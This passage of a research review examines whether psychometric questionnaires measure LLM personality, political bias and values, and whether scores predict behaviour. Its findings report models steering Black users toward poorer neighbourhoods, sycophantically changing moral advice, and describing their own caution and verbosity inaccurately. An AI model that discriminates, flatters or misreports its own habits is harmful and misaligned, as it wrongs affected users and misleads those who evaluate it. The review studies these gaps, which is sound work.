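Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the main defence of personality scores for models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, a version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families on the same 300-item inventory that Meyer and colleagues used, and added the Big Five Inventory and 11 tests of related characteristics.

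To get enough data for the statistics, the researchers gave each model every test item with 1,250 different prompts. In each prompt, they asked the model to answer in keeping with one of 50 short biographies, made up of everyday details such as "I like to remodel homes". They also varied the instructions and answer formats. They treated each combination of biography, instructions and answer format as one respondent and used it in all the tests, so they could correlate scores across tests.

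A model passed only if it met every criterion. Its answers to items measuring the same trait had to be consistent, and its scores on the two Big Five inventories had to agree. The two scores for the same trait, such as extraversion, had to correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for other traits, by at least .40 on average. The scores also had to relate to the 11 further tests at least as strongly as they do in people. Larger and instruction-tuned models did better. The base model PaLM 62B was not reliable on several traits, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, was. Serapio-García and colleagues limit their conclusion to some models "under specific prompting configurations".

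Uniform agreement can't easily explain this success, because it lowers consistency on a balanced inventory. The results differ from those of Meyer and colleagues mainly because the two studies define a respondent differently. Serapio-García and colleagues compared one model's answers under many prompts, while Meyer and colleagues compared many models without giving them a biography. A model may play different characters coherently and still have no distinctive profile of its own. The results of Serapio-García and colleagues matter more to someone who wants a chatbot with a particular character, and those of Meyer and colleagues to someone choosing between two models in their default state.

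The two sides disagree about whether the five traits stay separate when the prompts change. Sühr and colleagues also steered models towards particular personalities and did not find the five independent factors seen in people. Serapio-García and colleagues used a less demanding test and treated the full factor structure only as an exploratory question. For example, a model whose matching scales correlate at .85 and non-matching scales at .45 passes their test, although its traits overlap considerably.

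### Political bias with reversed statements

Pellert's later work uses some of these safeguards. In 2025 Faulborn and colleagues, including Pellert and Garcia, measured political bias in 11 models using 89 statements from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and from established surveys of values. They tested each statement in its original wording, as a paraphrase and in a version with the opposite political meaning. They introduced each version in ten ways and ran each prompt three times per model, which produced 88,110 responses. Most were free text, which a classifier sorted into agreement, disagreement or neutrality.

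For each political side, the researchers subtracted the share of disagreeing answers from the share of agreeing ones. The overall measure is

(right score − left score)/2

The overall bias score runs from −1 for left to +1 for right. A model that agrees with 80% of both left-wing and right-wing statements and disagrees with the rest scores 0.6 on each side, so its overall bias is zero. A constant tendency to agree therefore cancels out, as it would on a fully balanced inventory.

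None of the models was clearly right-wing, and the instruction-tuned ones generally leaned left. GPT-4 was near the centre. Base models averaged close to zero, but their scores depended heavily on how the researchers introduced each statement. One Llama 2 base model looked moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond". Asking for a number from 1 to 5 also shifted the results unpredictably, and the Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some models, notably GPT-3.5.

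These findings point the opposite way from the 2024 moral scores, which looked conservative. Both results could be correct, because the 2024 models were inference classifiers and moral foundations differ from policy positions. But the 2025 measure is better protected against models agreeing with every statement, and its results don't support a general claim that language models lean conservative.

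Faulborn and colleagues first tried to sort the free-text answers with a BART model trained for natural language inference, but it performed poorly against human labels, so they had to train it further on 1,320 hand-labelled answers. Recognising whether a text agrees with a statement is a different task from answering a questionnaire item, but the model's poor initial performance is a reason to check zero-shot labels before relying on them.

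### Human-like structure from the wording alone

A model may not have a real profile even if its answers show the same relations between traits as people's answers do. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) showed how much of this structure can be found without any answers. They used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from texts, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings.

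The items of the values questionnaire all describe what is important to someone, and this shared phrasing gives even opposed items similar embeddings. Pellert and colleagues therefore averaged the embeddings of all 57 items and subtracted the average from each one, a method they call SQuID. For example, the invented embeddings (10, 5, 0) and (8, 5, 2) have a correlation of +1. If the questionnaire's average is (9, 5, 1), subtracting it turns them into (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), which have a correlation of −1.

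The subtraction makes all the embeddings add up to zero, so some of them must point in opposite directions, and negative correlations are good evidence only if they occur between the right values. Pellert and colleagues compared the correlations for the 171 pairs among the 19 values with data pooled from people in 49 countries. With the best embedding model, the two sets of correlations agreed at r = .74, so the embeddings explained 55% of the variance in the human ones. The average alpha was .77, compared with .70 in people and about −.05 for random numbers.

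No model rated any item in this study, and an embedding of "It is important to her to care for nature" doesn't express a preference for nature. Much of the human-like structure can therefore come from the meaning of the items. If a chat model's scores for power and achievement rise and fall together, that may only show that it has learned what the words mean. The remaining 45% could reflect real differences between the two kinds of data, noise in people's answers or biases in the training text. Pellert and colleagues don't separate these explanations.

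Models may also have been trained on the questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that most of the models it examined were contaminated with widely used inventories, including the Big Five Inventory and versions of the values and moral questionnaires. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that their embedding models might have memorised the values items but doubt that this was crucial, since they never told the models what structure they were looking for.

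Researchers who want to use human-like structure as evidence about a model should first calculate how much of that structure the item embeddings predict. They could then repeat the comparison with newly written items, which a model can't have memorised.

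## Checking that the scores predict what a model does

A questionnaire with balanced items and stable answers can still fail to warn of harmful behaviour in tasks such as screening job applicants, which is what Pellert wants it to do. The 2024 paper did not test the link between scores and behaviour. Pellert and colleagues suggest, for example, studying models that can choose between search engines and other tools, to see whether those with risk-averse traits tend to avoid unreliable sources.

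This check matters more than the earlier ones for anyone who has to approve a model, because a somewhat noisy score that predicts behaviour on average is more useful for anticipating problems than a perfectly stable score that predicts nothing.

### How to compare scores with behaviour

The researcher scores several models on an inventory. Then, in fresh conversations that don't mention the inventory, the same models do a task in which the trait should show, such as writing reference letters if the trait is sexism. The researcher uses a fixed rule to convert each model's output into a number. If the inventory works, models that score higher on it should show more of the trait in the task.

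A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for sexism on a questionnaire, with 1 the most sexist, and 4, 5, 3, 1 and 2 for stereotyped language in their letters. The squared differences add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −.80. An employer who picked the model with the best questionnaire score would get the second most stereotyped letters of the five.

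A low correlation can also come from a noisy measure of the behaviour. If the questionnaire has reliability r₁ and the behaviour measure has reliability r₂, random error limits the expected correlation to √(r₁ × r₂). With reliabilities of .90 and .40, the limit is .60, so an observed correlation of .50 would be strong.

### Sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) gave three tests to 17 models. They made this comparison for 16 of them, because one model did not follow the task instructions well enough. Markus Strohmaier, the last author, also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The team measured sexism with the 22-item Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, which contains hostile statements ("Women are too easily offended") and seemingly kind ones ("Women should be cherished and protected by men"). They measured racism with the eight-item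 Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, which includes an item on whether Black people have received less than they deserve. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire for morality.

The models' answers were moderately stable under rewording. Jung and colleagues wrote a second version of each item and counted how often a model chose the same option for both. Most models did so for roughly 40 to 85% of the items. Most were within the range of 144 American participants, who also changed some of their answers. Reversing the order of the answer options, which hardly affects people, changed the models' answers more. After the reversal, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism inventory, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86%.

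Scores on related tests correlated much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (.47), and models that stressed authority tended to score higher on the seemingly kind form of sexism (.43). Those that stressed fairness tended to score lower on the hostile form (−.37). The meaning of the items alone might produce this pattern, even though it could be taken as evidence that the tests are valid.

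The team then observed three kinds of behaviour. Each model wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men of the same ages and occupations, and the researchers counted stereotypically male and female words. Each model also recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in whether they said they were white or Black. The researchers measured the gap in prosperity between the neighbourhoods recommended to each group, using a score that combined income, rent, unemployment and four other census figures. The models also gave advice on 227 moral dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the foundation in question.

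None of the tests predicted the corresponding behaviour. Across models, the correlations between scores and behaviour were weakly positive at best, and those for sexism and racism were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet it wrote of a female candidate, "Her warm and generous spirit makes her a beloved member of our community."

The housing result is the most solid of these, because the models differed far more from one another than repeated runs of one model did. Gemma 3 1B recommended about equally prosperous areas to white and Black users (a gap of 0.01), while Qwen 2.5 72B had the largest gap (3.21). In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap grew steadily with size, from 0.86 to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21. Jung and colleagues note that larger models in a family tended to behave worse despite better test scores. This may be partly because a model can steer people towards richer or poorer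 areas only if it can tell which are which. A small model may treat users equally because it chooses almost at random. Even so, the test would still be a poor guide to steering, because the models that steered more tended to get better scores.

The letters are weaker evidence. The printed list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so "her work" counts as a sign of stereotyping and "his work" doesn't. If the software followed that list, it inflated every model's sexism score, and some differences between models may only reflect how often they used pronouns. The scores were also close together, from 1.42 to 1.75, where 1 means no stereotyping. The moral advice varied little too. The share in favour of authority, for example, ranged only from .23 to .34, so there was little variation for a questionnaire to predict.

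Jung and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mismatch. A blunt statement about women may trigger a response learned in safety training that a request for a letter does not, and most people don't ask chatbots to answer on a fixed scale. They recommend tests that keep the psychological theory but observe behaviour in tasks that resemble real use.

### Items written for language models

Another possible reason is that the items concern human lives. Chat models may differ mainly in how often they refuse requests or add disclaimers, which no inventory written for people covers. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about such habits, for example "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Each of the 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times.

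Contreras used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers vary together, and kept 100 items in five scales. The scales were excellent by the usual internal standards, with alphas of .93 or higher and nearly the same five groups in each half of the runs.

To observe behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 everyday requests five times, which produced 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them on the same five traits. Three language models also rated the responses, except those from models made by their own developer.

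| Scale | A high score means the model... | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts and engages | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgment | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious, refuses unclear requests | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | is original and opinionated | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | .40 | .53 |

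The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only .09 with the human ratings (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). Noisy ratings can't explain this, because people and model judges agreed fairly well about the same models. Guardedness is the clearest failure, since it had the most reliable human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick's answers scored slightly below average on guardedness, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above average. Even verbosity is only a partial success. Its correlation was .40, but the confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

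Making the items more relevant to language models is therefore not enough. Contreras's scales covered the same habits that the raters judged, and they still failed on four of the five. The format may be part of the problem. Sixty of the 300 items described a situation and offered four possible responses. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the agree–disagree items about the same tendencies (an average correlation of −.07), so at most one of the two formats can match behaviour.

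The sample is small, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The average result rules out a moderate link across the five scales together, but not for each scale separately. The interval for boldness, for instance, runs from −.33 to .47.

Researchers who use only language models as judges to save money could miss the problem. Self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with the model judges' ratings, but only .18 with the human raters'. The difference was barely significant (p = .04) in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons, so it needs to be replicated, but it is a good reason to include human raters.

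### Questions about a specific action

Broad personality traits predict single acts weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Detecting a correlation of .20 would take about 190 models, by the same kind of calculation that gives about 50 for a correlation of .40. A study of 16 or 25 models would therefore probably miss a link as strong as the one in people. This is a fair defence of the Big Five, but a weaker one of Contreras's scales, which are much closer to the behaviour.

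Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) responded in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* by asking narrower questions. They used the theory of planned behaviour, which treats a person's intention to do a specific thing as the closest predictor of doing it. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47. One of the paper's examples is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", whereas a comparable Big Five item would ask whether the respondent is cautious in general.

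They tested 11 models on four tasks:

- In a card game, the models decided how many cards to turn over, with rewards and penalties among them.
- To measure sycophancy, the researchers had the models answer a moral dilemma, showed them a conflicting opinion and asked again.
- To measure honesty, they asked factual questions and checked how well the models' confidence fitted their answers and how it changed on review.
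- To measure implicit bias, they used a text version of a word-association test that looks for stereotypes.

Kocielnik and colleagues looked for a match between self-reports and behaviour within each model, whereas Jung and Contreras compared different models. They varied the sampling temperature (which controls randomness), the random seed and the system prompt, and asked about two opposing policies, such as judging independently and deferring when uncertain. This gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per model and task. The table shows the average correlations when the self-report and the behavioural task were in the same conversation and when they were in separate ones. The last column shows how consistent the behaviour was between the two setups.

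| Task | One conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within one conversation, the first three tasks average .40, close to the human figure for intentions. Big Five scores reached no more than .07 on the same tasks. On the implicit bias task, when a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias, its associations were more stereotyped. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a mismatch because the test measures associations outside deliberate control, but including this task lowers the average to .25. Models also differ widely, from .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

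If a model answers the questionnaire and does the task in the same conversation, it can read its own answers during the task, so a match between the two is easy to overrate. With separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall. For sycophancy, the self-reports stayed fairly similar (.59) but the behaviour changed completely, apparently because the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour it was meant to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore advise anyone testing a model for safety to run the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

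The separate arrangement is a severe test because, without the questionnaire in context, only the temperature, seed and system prompt connect a model's answers to its behaviour, and these may not change either very much. Even if the correlation within one model is near zero, the questionnaire could still help distinguish a cautious model from a reckless one. Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences in self-reports between models were associated with differences in behaviour, and they consider self-reports useful for choosing a model. But eleven models provide little support for that advice, particularly given what Jung and Contreras found with larger samples.

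Kocielnik and colleagues also replaced the varied settings with 30 character descriptions, to give the models a firmer identity. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But no model gained a link between self-report and behaviour, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38. A company that gives its chatbot a careful, honest character may therefore get one that reliably describes itself that way but doesn't act on it.

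### Pellert's move to observing behaviour

Researchers can also skip the questionnaire and study a model's choices directly. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) did this with three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*. Pellert is the last author.

They repeated an experiment from 2014, in which more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival played simple two-person games. Both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets S points and the other gets T. With S = 2 and T = 13, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, although both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.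 With S = 8 and T = 7, a player always scores more by cooperating. Combining eleven values of S with eleven of T gives 121 games, and each model played each one 20 times. The prompts called the choices A and B, because words such as "cooperate" seemed to make the models recall game theory instead of using the payoffs.

Llama's cooperation rates across the 121 games correlated .89 with human rates. The Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction for fully rational players, already correlates .78 with human choices, so Llama's result is less striking than it sounds. Qwen followed the equilibrium closely (.93). Mistral matched neither people nor the equilibrium as well, and it cooperated in 72% of its plays, compared with 48% for people and 40% for Llama.

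Llama's resemblance to people also depended on how the researchers obtained the answers. When they asked for a single letter, its choices looked almost random. The human-like pattern appeared fully only when the prompt led Llama through several steps of reasoning and Qwen filtered out replies with faulty logic or arithmetic. Cera Palatsi and colleagues compare this filter to an attention check in a survey. They had also revised the prompts until the answers seemed plausible, so games that no human has played provide a fairer test. They extended the grid to 441 games and preregistered a human experiment to test Llama's predictions for the 320 new ones.

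Later work gives a reason to wait for such results. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people across 100 rounds of the game, and no model matched the human cooperation rate. Open models mostly cooperated more than people did. In one setup, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

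Cera Palatsi and colleagues gave the models no inventory, so their 2025 study can't be used to check whether trait scores predict behaviour. Llama came close to the human averages, but this isn't evidence of a human-like personality, because an average need not resemble any one player. The original researchers had sorted the human players into types, such as the 30% who seemed to care most about not falling behind the other player and the 17% who nearly always cooperated.

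The grid measures behaviour better than a single game because it shows which payoffs a model responds to as well as how often it cooperates. Mistral, for instance, cooperated less once T exceeded the 10 points for mutual cooperation. A researcher could give several dozen models an agreeableness scale and the 121 games in separate conversations, then check whether the more agreeable models cooperate more when defecting would earn them more points.
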